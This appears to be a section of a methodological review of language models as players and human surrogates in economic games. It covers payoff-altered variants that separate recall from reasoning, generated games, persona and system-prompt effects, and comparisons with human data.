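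Changing a game's numbers without changing their order reveals when a model is recalling a particular number. A model that offers 40 points because it was trained on reports that people offer 40 out of 100 would still offer 40 when the total is 70. But a model that recalls the human average as a percentage would offer 28, which would not look odd.

### Payoffs that contradict the familiar answer

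A divergent-payoff variant changes a familiar game so that the well-known answer is no longer the profitable one. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this with rock-paper-scissors, where the usual answer is to play each action a third of the time. In the altered game, rock beats scissors by 4 points to 0, the other two wins are worth 3 points to 1, and a draw gives both players 2. The equilibrium is now to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, because every action earns 2 points on average against that mix. An opponent who always chose rock would average 2.33 points a round against a player who still played each action a third of the time.

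Each of six models played 50 rounds against every other model and against itself. Fifty rounds are barely enough to tell the two answers apart, because a player who chooses paper with probability one half could easily choose it anywhere from 36% to 64% of the time. Over 300 rounds, this range narrows to 44–56%. Even a clear departure from the equilibrium would not prove recall, because models often fail to carry out a mixed strategy they have calculated correctly, as Foster found.

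The ultimatum game avoids this problem because the responder's best reply doesn't require randomness. In one SILICA variant, Bin Tareaf paid the responder 40 points instead of nothing for rejecting a division of the 100 points. A player who wants as many points as possible should now reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40, while one who repeats the usual human result should reject only offers below about 30.

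Both players reject an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 50, so only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish them. In the original test, the offers came from another copy of the same model, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed set of nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. He ran 20 games per offer, under both the normal and the altered payoffs.

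The table below shows the results four simple rules would produce under the altered payoffs if a responder received each offer once. Accepting an offer of 40 counts as correct, although rejecting it earns the same.

| Rule | Offers rejected | Correct decisions | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn as many points as possible | 10 to 37 | 9 of 9 | 41.7 |
| Reject offers up to 30 | 10 to 30 | 7 of 9 | 40.6 |
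| Reject everything | All | 6 of 9 | 40.0 |
| Accept everything | None | 3 of 9 | 32.2 |

Neither the share of correct decisions nor the points earned shows whether a model is relying on recall. Bin Tareaf set the cut-off for "follows payoffs" in advance at 70% correct decisions, but a model that kept a human threshold of 30 would score 78% and pass. He noticed that a model can also score high by rejecting nearly everything, so he relied on where the threshold fell instead.

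### Where the twelve models drew the line

The thresholds below appear to be the highest offer that each model rejected, so the correct value with the altered payoffs is 37.

| Response to the altered payoffs | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the correct place | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
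| Threshold appeared only with the altered payoffs | Qwen3-32B (30) |
| Threshold did not move | Three models |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

R1-Distill rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its decisions fitted the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for all twelve models. Bin Tareaf describes it as the only model with a correct threshold. By the definition above, however, Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 is one step too high, not short of the target as he writes. Accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 both yield 40, so Qwen2.5-7B's threshold may be just as good, though its decisions were perhaps less consistent.

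R1-Distill was also the only model in the group with special training in reasoning. The Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, but Bin Tareaf switched it off. The other models may have failed because they had to answer without first working through the payoffs. Running the Qwen3 models with reasoning on would test this, and would also show whether the result holds for more than one small model.

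Qwen3-32B is the model most likely to have used a recalled threshold. It had no threshold in the normal game, but it rejected offers up to 30 when rejection paid 40. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. A threshold near 30 matches the human result, but a model that calculated the benefit of rejection imprecisely could make the same small mistakes. A second variant in which rejection pays 60 would distinguish these explanations, because a recalled threshold would stay near 30 and a roughly calculated one would rise.

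Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including offers of 10 points when it would have received 40 for rejecting them. Bin Tareaf considers this a failure to respond to the situation, but it could also reflect a preference for the largest combined total. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the normal game, accepting an offer of 10 gives the two players 100 points between them, while rejecting it gives them 40. Qwen3-8B also cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma and put all its points into the public good, as a player with that preference would. A habit of choosing the more agreeable option would also explain these results. Giving the responder 120 points for a rejection would help distinguish the two explanations, because rejecting would then produce the larger total.

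Whether a payoff is divergent depends on the player's goal. Before describing a move as recalled, researchers have to specify that goal and check that other reasonable goals do not lead to the same move.

### Altered versions of other games

In SILICA's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more in every round whatever the partner does. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models compared defected at the end with no incentive to do so. Last-round defection is a standard part of published accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, and weak arithmetic would be expected to cause mistakes in earlier rounds too. The timing is therefore some of the study's clearest evidence of recall, although it concerns only one feature of play.

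The same variant cannot show whether the models' high cooperation rates come from recall. Ten of the twelve models already cooperated in at least 73% of rounds in the standard game. When cooperation also becomes the most profitable action, a model should keep cooperating whether it calculates the payoffs, recalls a cooperative script or has a cooperative disposition. To test these ten models, researchers would have to make the payoffs reward defection more strongly, for example by exchanging the 3 and the 1. The altered payoffs need to conflict with what the model already does, which isn't always what people are known to do.

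One variant of the 11–20 game pays the bonus for asking for more than the other player instead of less. If any higher request earns the bonus, asking for 20 is best whatever the other player does. A model that still asks for 17, the most common human request in the original game, is not following the payoffs. A request for 20 is much less informative, because a model that always picks the largest number would ask for 20 in both versions.

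In the altered naming game, players gain by choosing different names. This change does not reverse convention formation, which Bin Tareaf gives as one reason for calling that finding robust. In a test of recall, however, such a result would suggest that the agents are recalling the original game, since players who follow the payoffs should stop agreeing once agreement no longer earns them anything.

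Another approach keeps the payoffs and changes the opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies and each other. The models played in very different styles, though they had presumably read the same literature. The researchers consider this strong evidence of reasoning over memorisation. It is evidence against the models having all memorised the same strategy, but the literature describes many strategies, and two models could have learned to favour different ones. The researchers also cite the models' written explanations, which mention patterns in the opponent's moves, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

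### Random payoff tables

Researchers can test a large set of games instead of altering a single famous one. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* uses all 144 games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. The outcomes are worth 1 to 4 points to each player. The set includes the prisoner's dilemma and many games with no common name, so an experimenter can compare famous and obscure games of the same size in the same format.

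Drawing the payoffs at random produces far more games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with payoffs from −9 to 9. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for the probability with which each player should choose each action.

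They scored an answer by how much the players could gain by deviating from it. Let *A* be the table of the row player's payoffs, *p* the row player's probabilities and *q* the column player's. The score, called exploitability, is

*E* = max(*Aq*) − min(*pA*).

Here max(*Aq*) is the most the row player could earn against *q*, and min(*pA*) is the least the row player could earn by playing *p*. The two are equal in equilibrium, so *E* is 0. Nie and colleagues divided *E* by twice the range of the payoffs and counted a result below 0.10 as a success. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, for example, an answer with a 60–40 mix for one player and a 50–50 mix for the other succeeds, because *E* is 0.2 and dividing it by 4 gives 0.05. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted.

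| Method | 2 × 2 games | 3 × 3 games | 5 × 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three solved examples in the prompt | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| For each player, the single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Nie and colleagues report that the untrained model was perfect on textbook games and conclude that this apparent skill was recall, not computation. The comparison doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Some of the best-known textbook games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, are not zero-sum, and questions about them often require only the name of an action, whereas the random games required two complete sets of probabilities in a fixed data format. Recall also can't explain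 the decline from 34% to 2%, since random games of all three sizes are equally unfamiliar and the larger ones are harder.

The format may have caused many of the failures. A simple rule that never randomises solved 72% of the smallest games, more than twice as many as the model did. Only 8% of the larger Qwen3-32B's answers were valid, so the researchers sensibly did not treat its score as a test of reasoning. To isolate recall, they would have to test the textbook games and equally difficult unfamiliar games in the same format.

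The researchers also used this kind of control to test whether their trained models failed on 12 × 12 games because the answers had become too long or because the games had become too difficult. They hid 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The model trained on solved games succeeded in 95% of these, but in only 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games. Both kinds of game required answers of the same length, so length alone cannot explain the failures.

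A model can also fail after it has understood the game and its opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do and calculated the best reply to that stated belief. The best reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's move in 8.5% of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1% when each had three. An experimenter who looked only at the moves could easily have mistaken this failure to act on beliefs for reliance on a familiar answer.

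### Generated card games

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open-weight models, but *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including current commercial ones, on betting card games. A program builds each game by randomly choosing its deck, hands, betting rounds and special rules. In one example, which uses eight cards, each player holds three, bets in up to two rounds and may pay to see one of the opponent's cards. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 points for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

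The program rejected games that lasted too long, favoured one seat too strongly or contained rules that almost never applied. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, from which the researchers selected 50 that differed as much as possible from each other. The models played 40,412 matches. To cancel out luck, each pair of models played every deal setup twice, swapping seats. If a reply was still unreadable after minor repairs, the program played a random legal move, but this affected at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

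GPT-6 Astra had the highest average result, 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.52 to 0.94), but three other models were close enough that one of them might actually be better. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, at −2.56. In the 27 games for which the researchers could calculate exact equilibria, the strongest models did as well as an equilibrium player would, while weaker models lost. This is good evidence that the leading models' strategic skill goes beyond recalling answers to famous games.

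Shadarevian and colleagues state that a new game rules out a memorised solution but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge. Their games belong to the same family as simple forms of poker, so a model can draw on training text about bluffing and pot sizes. That is acceptable in a test of skill, because a good human player would use the same knowledge, but it would be a flaw if the models were standing in for people who had never played poker.

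The results also suggest that the ranking reflects planning under uncertainty more than understanding of another player. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.0 chips in the third of games where a good decision depends most on how the rest of the deal unfolds, compared with 1.8 chips in the third where it depends least. The gap did not widen in this way in games where the best action depends heavily on who the opponent is. Each match lasted only one deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits.

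A language model can also write the new games, as in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025). Researchers can then replace the whole collection whenever they suspect models have seen it. But a model that writes a game draws on games in its training data, so the rules may be less new than they look. If a program instead generates the games from a fixed set of parameters, it is easier to inspect how the games are related.

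### New games need new human players

Researchers can use an equilibrium to judge skill in a game that nobody has played. But a surrogate claim needs human data, which a new game lacks until people have played it. Manning and Horton (2026) collected such data on a large scale in *General Social Agents*. Their model was GPT-4o, so the study is mainly of interest for its method.

The researchers began with ten prompts based on a theory of how many steps ahead people think. They chose the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the published human choices in the 11–20 game and checked it on two published variants. They then used the same mixture to predict play in four new games. Players chose a number from 1 to 10 in three of the games and from 1 to 7 in the other. The researchers preregistered the design and ran the models before collecting any human data, so they could not adjust the prompts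 to fit the new results. The final sample contained 955 people.

They measured prediction error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)],

where *P*(*x*) is the share of people who choose *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the share of model replies that do. *D* is 0 for a perfect match and becomes large when the model almost never gives an answer that many people choose. In the four new games, the theory-based prompts reduced the error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without any such instructions.

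The new games were necessary because a model can match human play in a familiar game perfectly just by repeating fixed answers. As a control, Manning and Horton built a mixture of prompts that each told the model always to pick a particular number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, this mixture reproduced the original human distribution perfectly. But it did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o on both published variants, because it gave the same answers whatever the payoffs were.

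The new games also showed how quickly a human anchor can become out of date. In the basic version with numbers from 1 to 10, people most often chose 8, whereas the most common choice in the original game corresponds to 7. Manning and Horton found the differences from the original results somewhat surprising, since the games have the same strategic structure. But they had also reduced the bonus from 20 to 10, while each step down still cost one point. In equilibrium, every request that players use must earn the same on average, so for requests below 10,

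*x* + 10 × P(other player asks for *x* + 1) = 10.

This gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for requests of 10, 9, 8 and 7, with an average of 8. The original equilibrium has an average of 16.75, which corresponds to 6.75 on the new scale. The smaller bonus makes low requests less attractive and could explain part of the change, although people are not equilibrium players and the new participants came from an online platform instead of a university. Even a modest change to a game's numbers can alter the human result that a model is supposed to match.

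Manning and Horton next defined a population of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. In some games both players could win the bonus, and in others only one could. They drew 1,500 games at random, and 4,249 people in the final sample played 1,490 of them. Random sampling lets the researchers generalise from these games to all 883,320, but not to games outside that population.

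On average, the theory-based prompts gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited strategic reasoning did. They gave only 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely. GPT-4o without instructions therefore predicted people less well than the uniform guess did (1.22 / 1.54 = 0.79), and so did the equilibrium and the model of limited reasoning. The exact ratios depend on how much random play the researchers added to the predictions. The prompts contain real information about human play but miss most individual choices. Their most likely number matched 24% of people's choices, compared with about 9% for a random pick.

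All of these games are related to one original game, and success within a family of games may not extend to other families. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used people's earlier behaviour to write short descriptions for a model to follow. They tested these on new versions of public goods games, bargaining games and the money-request games from Manning and Horton. Descriptions based on behaviour in the same family of games improved the model's predictions of how people would play. Descriptions based on a different family had uneven effects and sometimes made the predictions worse than using no description. A new version of a familiar game is therefore a much easier test than a different kind of game.

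Researchers can learn more from a new game when they have both human data and a calculated optimum. With only one, they could not tell whether a model was becoming more like people or simply better at the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares people's estimates of their expected payoffs in 121 games with language models' estimates and with the theoretical values. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came closer than the other language models to both the human estimates and the theoretical values but matched neither perfectly.

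Publishing the human results also limits how long a game remains new to models. Na and colleagues checked that their three sets of human data had appeared only after the knowledge cutoffs of the models in their main analyses. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on those results, so the games could be as contaminated as the originals for them. A generator can produce another game in seconds, but claiming that models can stand in for people in that game requires a new group of people to play it.

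## What is measured when the model is given a persona or a goal?

Manning and Horton improved GPT-4o's predictions of human play by telling it how many steps ahead to think. Many experimenters go further and use the prompt to assign the model a persona or a goal. A persona is a character, identity or trait, such as "a fair player" or "a retired teacher". A goal can be as short as "maximise your points". Either one supplies part of the behaviour that the experiment is supposed to reveal.

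### Instructions that contain the answer

Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is selfish and asks it to divide 100 points, and the model keeps 95. The model evidently understands the word "selfish" and follows the instruction. The result is not evidence that the model itself is selfish, because the same model might keep only 20 points if told to be generous. Psychologists call this kind of result a manipulation check. It confirms that the instruction took effect, which is necessary for interpreting the main finding.

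The economist John Horton ran one of the first experiments of this kind, on versions of GPT-3. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes its design. The model played a dictator who chose between two ways of dividing money. In one choice from the human experiments that Horton followed, the dictator could take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700.

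| Horton's instruction | Choice that it implies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You only care about your own payoff" | 600 and 300 | 600 is more than 500 |
| "You only care about the total payoff of both players" | 500 and 700 | 1,200 is more than 900 |
| "You only care about fairness between players" | 500 and 700 | A gap of 200 is smaller than a gap of 300 |

Each instruction leaves one correct answer, which takes only simple arithmetic to find. The most advanced version of GPT-3 followed the instructions, while older versions chose the same way whatever Horton told them. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can act on a stated preference. The last two instructions lead to the same choice here, so the choice alone does not show which of them a model was following.

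Phelps and Russell extended the method to five roles: cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and control. Each role was a short description, such as a "ruthless equities trader" or a "selfless philanthropist". GPT-3.5 played the dictator game once and the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, including against tit for tat. The researchers collected 32,400 observations, which they treat as equivalent to 450 human participants. GPT-3.5 gave or cooperated the most in the altruistic and cooperative roles, less in the control role, and the least in the selfish and competitive roles.

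The descriptions prescribe this order, so observing it mainly confirms that GPT-3.5 could follow them. Results that the descriptions did not settle are more informative, such as the cooperative and altruistic roles adjusting to the opponent's behaviour in repeated games. Only three of the ten hypotheses received convincing support, so even simple roles did not make the model's play easy to predict. The model is old, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

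Bin Tareaf found larger effects in the small open-weight models he tested. Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with a plain persona and in none with a self-interested one. But two players who defect in all ten rounds earn 10 points each, while two who always cooperate earn 30 each, so a self-interested player who expects its partner to reciprocate has good reason to cooperate until near the end. The two models may have imitated a common idea of selfish people instead of working out how to earn the most.

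Other models hardly reacted. Qwen2.5-14B's cooperation rate moved by no more than 9 percentage points under any of the changes that Bin Tareaf classifies as design, including the self-interested persona. The model may have cooperated because cooperation earns more points in the long run, or the persona may have had no effect on its choices. A researcher could test this by telling the self-interested model that its partner will cooperate whatever happens. Defection then earns more points in every round, so a model that still cooperates is not trying to maximise its own points.

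Assigning a goal is less of a problem for claims about strategic skill, because a researcher can only score a move against a goal. If a model is told to maximise its own points and defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the move is correct, but it is not a sign of greed. Cooperation is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the payoffs or may have a cooperative tendency that the instruction did not override. Comprehension questions can help distinguish these explanations.

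### A model without a persona still has a character

Chatbots have a learned role even when researchers leave out the persona and observe their default play, because alignment trains them to be helpful and harmless assistants. Gao and colleagues argue that this training makes models more prosocial than people and reduces the variety of their answers.

The assistant's manner can also affect tests that aren't meant to measure kindness. When Gao and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to explain its requests in the 11–20 game, it said that it chose larger numbers out of fairness, so that the other player could gain more. A request for 20 gives the other player a chance to win the bonus by asking for 19. But researchers use this game to measure depth of reasoning, and they score a request for 20 as showing no strategic reasoning, even if the player chose it out of consideration. If the model's explanation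 is right, its score partly reflected consideration for the other player.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested the default more systematically in the dictator game by varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. One version was empty, three were very short (such as "You are a helpful assistant"), and four were long prompts associated with DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Eight models each had $10 to divide. The researchers worded the request in ten neutral ways and repeated each wording ten times, for up to 100 answers per combination of model and system prompt.

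Most models typically split the money evenly, whereas people give away 28% on average. When models didn't split it evenly, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money, while Qwen2.5 kept more than the others. The empty and short system prompts produced similar results in every model except Mixtral. The long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini considerably more generous, but the one from Claude had little effect.

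Each model converted its own written answers into numbers, so a model that misread its answers would distort its own results. The article also contradicts itself about Llama and DeepSeek. It lists both among the models that a long prompt made more generous, but later describes Llama's splits as largely unaffected by the system prompt and DeepSeek's as stable in all settings. The finding is therefore clearest for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, which both now have newer successors.

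Results can also be unstable when the model is given no persona. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested GPT-4.1 in the prisoner's dilemma with a minimal prompt. Replacing one sentence and moving it to another position raised cooperation from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40.

Researchers could instead use a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models avoid some of the faults of simulated users, but adds that base models are also sensitive to the prompt. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the prompt has to establish who is playing.

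Whether the assistant's character is a problem depends on the construct. If researchers want to know how a chatbot will treat the people who use it, they should study this character, preferably with the product's real system prompt. If they want to know how the model would behave without any character, they can't find out by prompting it. A default cooperation rate is best described as the rate for a particular model with a particular system prompt.

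### What the model assumes about everything else

Human participants come to an experiment with an age, an income and a past, but a simulated person has only the features in the prompt, and the model has to fill in the rest. When a researcher changes one feature in the prompt, the model may also fill in the unstated ones differently.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this with shopping decisions. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at one of 40 products, and varied the price across 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price. They then asked what the customer had paid for the product last time. The answer rose with the current price, although a price that an experimenter sets today cannot change what a customer paid before. The model's answers about the price of competing products and the number of days until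 expiry also rose.

These associations are reasonable in ordinary life, where a high price often means an expensive shop. In an experiment, they mix the effect of the price with the effects of everything else the model assumes. Gui and Toubia also asked 991 people whether they would buy the products. Fewer people said yes as prices rose, but GPT-4o mini's simulated customers were most likely to buy at intermediate prices.

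Personas in games can also differ in more than the trait being studied. In Phelps and Russell's experiment, the model may assume that a "ruthless equities trader" faces equally ruthless opponents and that a "selfless philanthropist" is rich enough not to need the money. Either assumption could affect how the model plays, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of altruism.

Lin and colleagues describe the problem in the language of causal inference. Let *x* stand for a type of person, *a* for the experimental condition and *L* for the features in the prompt. The average result in a simulation is

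average = Σ P(*x* | *a*, *L*) × (average choice of type *x* in condition *a*), with the sum taken over all types.

In a randomised experiment with people, the mix of types is the same in each condition apart from chance, so P(*x* | *a*, *L*) does not depend on *a*. In a simulation it can depend on *a*, so Lin and colleagues argue that researchers should treat simulated experiments as observational studies, in which different kinds of people may end up in different conditions.

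Suppose that trusting players cooperate 80% of the time and wary players 30%, and that a larger reward for defecting lowers both rates by 10 points. If 60% of players are trusting in both conditions, average cooperation falls from 60% to 50%. But if the larger reward also leads the model to simulate a harsher world where only 40% of players are trusting, cooperation falls to 40%. The measured effect is then 20 points, twice the true effect of 10.

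To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about features that the experiment could not have changed, such as race and citizenship. They called these negative control outcomes. In one experiment, 100 simulated people, described only by age and sex, read a statement that favoured one answer to a political question. Each person went through both conditions 30 times, and a separate branch of the conversation asked about each control feature. Lin and colleagues measured the difference between conditions as

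*D* = ½ Σ |P(*z* | condition 1) − P(*z* | condition 2)|, with the sum taken over all possible answers *z*.

*D* is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Most models showed substantial differences, both in this experiment and in conversations about books or films. Adding details such as income and education to the persona sometimes increased the differences at first, but details directly related to the topic usually reduced them.

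Chance alone produces a positive *D*, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 30 trials per condition and no real shift, *D* averages about 0.10 if half of the answers name a certain feature, and about 0.05 if 95% of the answers are the same. Adding details to a persona makes its answers less varied, so *D* could fall partly because chance adds less to it. The estimated effects also changed as the first details were added but then stabilized, which is further evidence that the original personas left something important unspecified.

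Neither study used games, but one result from the dictator game may have the same problem. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. The model may have assumed that someone who divides a large sum is already rich. An experimenter could check this by asking the model about the dictator's income in a separate conversation and comparing the answers for small and large sums.

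The available remedies can introduce new errors. Gui and Toubia stated the price of competing products so that the model would not have to guess it, but then simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the alternative. Real shoppers are less attentive and have other reasons to choose a drink. In another test, they gradually increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then worsened, perhaps because the model overweighted each stated detail.

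Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price is random. Predictions improved in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change.

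Explaining the experiment's design to the model is reasonable when the model is predicting what people will do, but it is a poor solution when the experiment tests the model's own disposition, because the explanation can reveal which result the experimenter expects.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Researchers who use models as surrogates for people often run the same prompt many times and compare the answers with those of a group of people. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but they do not add people with different values, habits and experiences.

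Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of the 11–20 game with each of eight models. All eight models' choices differed significantly from those of 108 people, and some models gave the same answer more than 98% of the time. The researchers then collected choices and background data from another 143 people in the United States, and described these people to the models by gender, age, race, employment, marital status, income, education and religion. The descriptions did not make the models' answers more varied or more human-like.

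The models also responded differently from people when the rules changed. In one variant, a request for 20 wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People choose 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played exactly as before. In another variant, every request from 11 to 19 costs the player the same amount. The distribution of human choices hardly changes, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed markedly.

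Results from dictator games are similar. Ma, in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, compared models under different personas and found that a human identity alone did not produce human-like giving. The effect of a persona varied by model and prompt, with no clear pattern. Ma used a summary of earlier research as the human standard and acknowledges that this choice is debatable.

Stronger personas can produce more variety, but the researcher then decides what kind. Nakajima gave GPT-4.1 16 personas that combined two age bands with three pairs of traits: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. Half of the personas had mostly cooperative traits. Each persona played six games per condition. Nakajima had set a broad reference range of 36% to 63% in advance for the average rate of cooperation in the first round. Three of the four conditions fell within it,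 and the fourth missed by about one percentage point.

This test is easy to pass because the average depends on the mixture of personas. The cooperative half cooperated between 51 and 72 points more often than the other half. Take a gap of 60 points and an overall average of 43%, so that the two halves cooperate at 73% and 13%. With *k* cooperative personas out of 16, the average is

13% + 60% × *k*/16.

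Any number of cooperative personas from 7 to 13 would put the average inside the range, so a pass is weak evidence that the mixture resembles a human population.

Nakajima also tested how the personas responded when the chance of another round rose from 10% to 90%, which gives players more reason to protect future cooperation. First-round cooperation rose by about 8 percentage points with each of two wordings. But the 95% intervals ran from about −17 or −18 points to +33, so the true effect could be negative, zero, or large and positive. Although the panel had passed most of the checks on its averages, this test did not give a useful estimate of how it responded to the change.

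The small number of personas explains much of this uncertainty. If there are *N* games in total, *m* games per persona, and a share *r* of the variation lies between personas, the effective number of independent games is roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Each condition had 96 games, six for each of 16 personas. Nakajima's estimates of *r* depend on the statistical method. With the higher estimates, from 0.855 to 0.961, the formula gives an effective sample size of 16.5 to 18.2 games, so the 96 games provide little more information than one game from each persona.

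### How close do models come to human results?

Bin Tareaf compared models with human anchors using equivalence tests, which require positive evidence that a difference is small. For public goods games, the 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within 10 percentage points of zero.

Eight of eleven models passed in the first round, and none passed in the tenth. The table shows contributions as a percentage of a player's points, for some of the models and for a simple program that contributes more when other players contribute more.

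| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Conditional-cooperation program | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

The first-round agreement is weaker than it looks. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in every run, which matches the human average but could reflect a preference for an even number. Qwen2.5-7B was barely within the margin. Over the ten rounds, seven models increased their contributions, three did not change them, and only Qwen3-32B reduced them. The simple program came much closer to the human decline than any language model did.

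The option to punish others raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Researchers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether punishment helps a group cooperate, even from a model that matches people in the first round.

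The other games gave little support for using these models as surrogates. Only one of the twelve models passed the test for ultimatum offers, and none passed for dictator giving. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. These were small models and larger ones might do better, but *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* found close agreement with people in models of this kind.

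That study used 121 single-round games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Players always earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. The points for cooperating alone ranged from 0 to 10, and those for defecting alone from 5 to 15, so the set included prisoner's dilemmas as well as games where cooperation is the best choice. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B without personas.

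Llama came closest to the human pattern, while Qwen mostly followed the equilibrium. You could hardly have seen this difference from their average cooperation rates, because both models were 8 or 9 points away from the human average. People cooperated 48.0% of the time, Llama 40.2% and Qwen 56.8%.

The match also depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. When they asked Llama for only a letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only with the last of four methods, in which Llama reasoned in guided steps and another model filtered out replies with faulty logic. The researchers did not filter the human answers this way. If a method is chosen because its results look human, the same human data can no longer serve as an independent test. The study's preregistered predictions for new games avoid this problem, but people have to play those games before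 the predictions can be tested.

Even a perfect match between averages would not show that a model reproduces individual behavior. The original researchers had sorted the participants into types, including 17% who always cooperated and 12% who chose with no clear pattern. If the second group cooperates half of the time and everyone outside these two groups defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the average cooperation rate is 17% + 6% = 23%. A model that cooperates at random in 23% of its replies gives the same average, even though none of its simulated people cooperate consistently. The study limits its claims to group averages, which is appropriate for this evidence. A claim about individuals would require each simulated person to play several games and show a consistent pattern.

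Gui and Toubia cite Hewitt and colleagues' (2024) study of 70 survey experiments, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects but were generally too large. They also cite a study of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations reproduced only about half of the effects. A high correlation can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but it does not make the predicted effect sizes reliable.

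### Horton's defence of assigned preferences

Horton defends assigning preferences to language models by comparing the models with *homo economicus*, the imagined person of economic theory. Economists give this person preferences, information and a budget, then work out how he would act. They do not claim to have discovered the preferences. Horton proposes that researchers use language models in the same way and calls such a model *homo silicus*.

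A researcher can answer the charge of circularity by studying what follows from a preference given to the model instead of the preference itself. In one of Horton's experiments, models acted as employers and chose between applicants with different levels of experience. When he introduced a minimum wage, the models shifted towards more experienced applicants, as people also do. An instruction to hire someone does not dictate this shift, so such a simulation can suggest a hypothesis or expose a design problem before researchers recruit participants.

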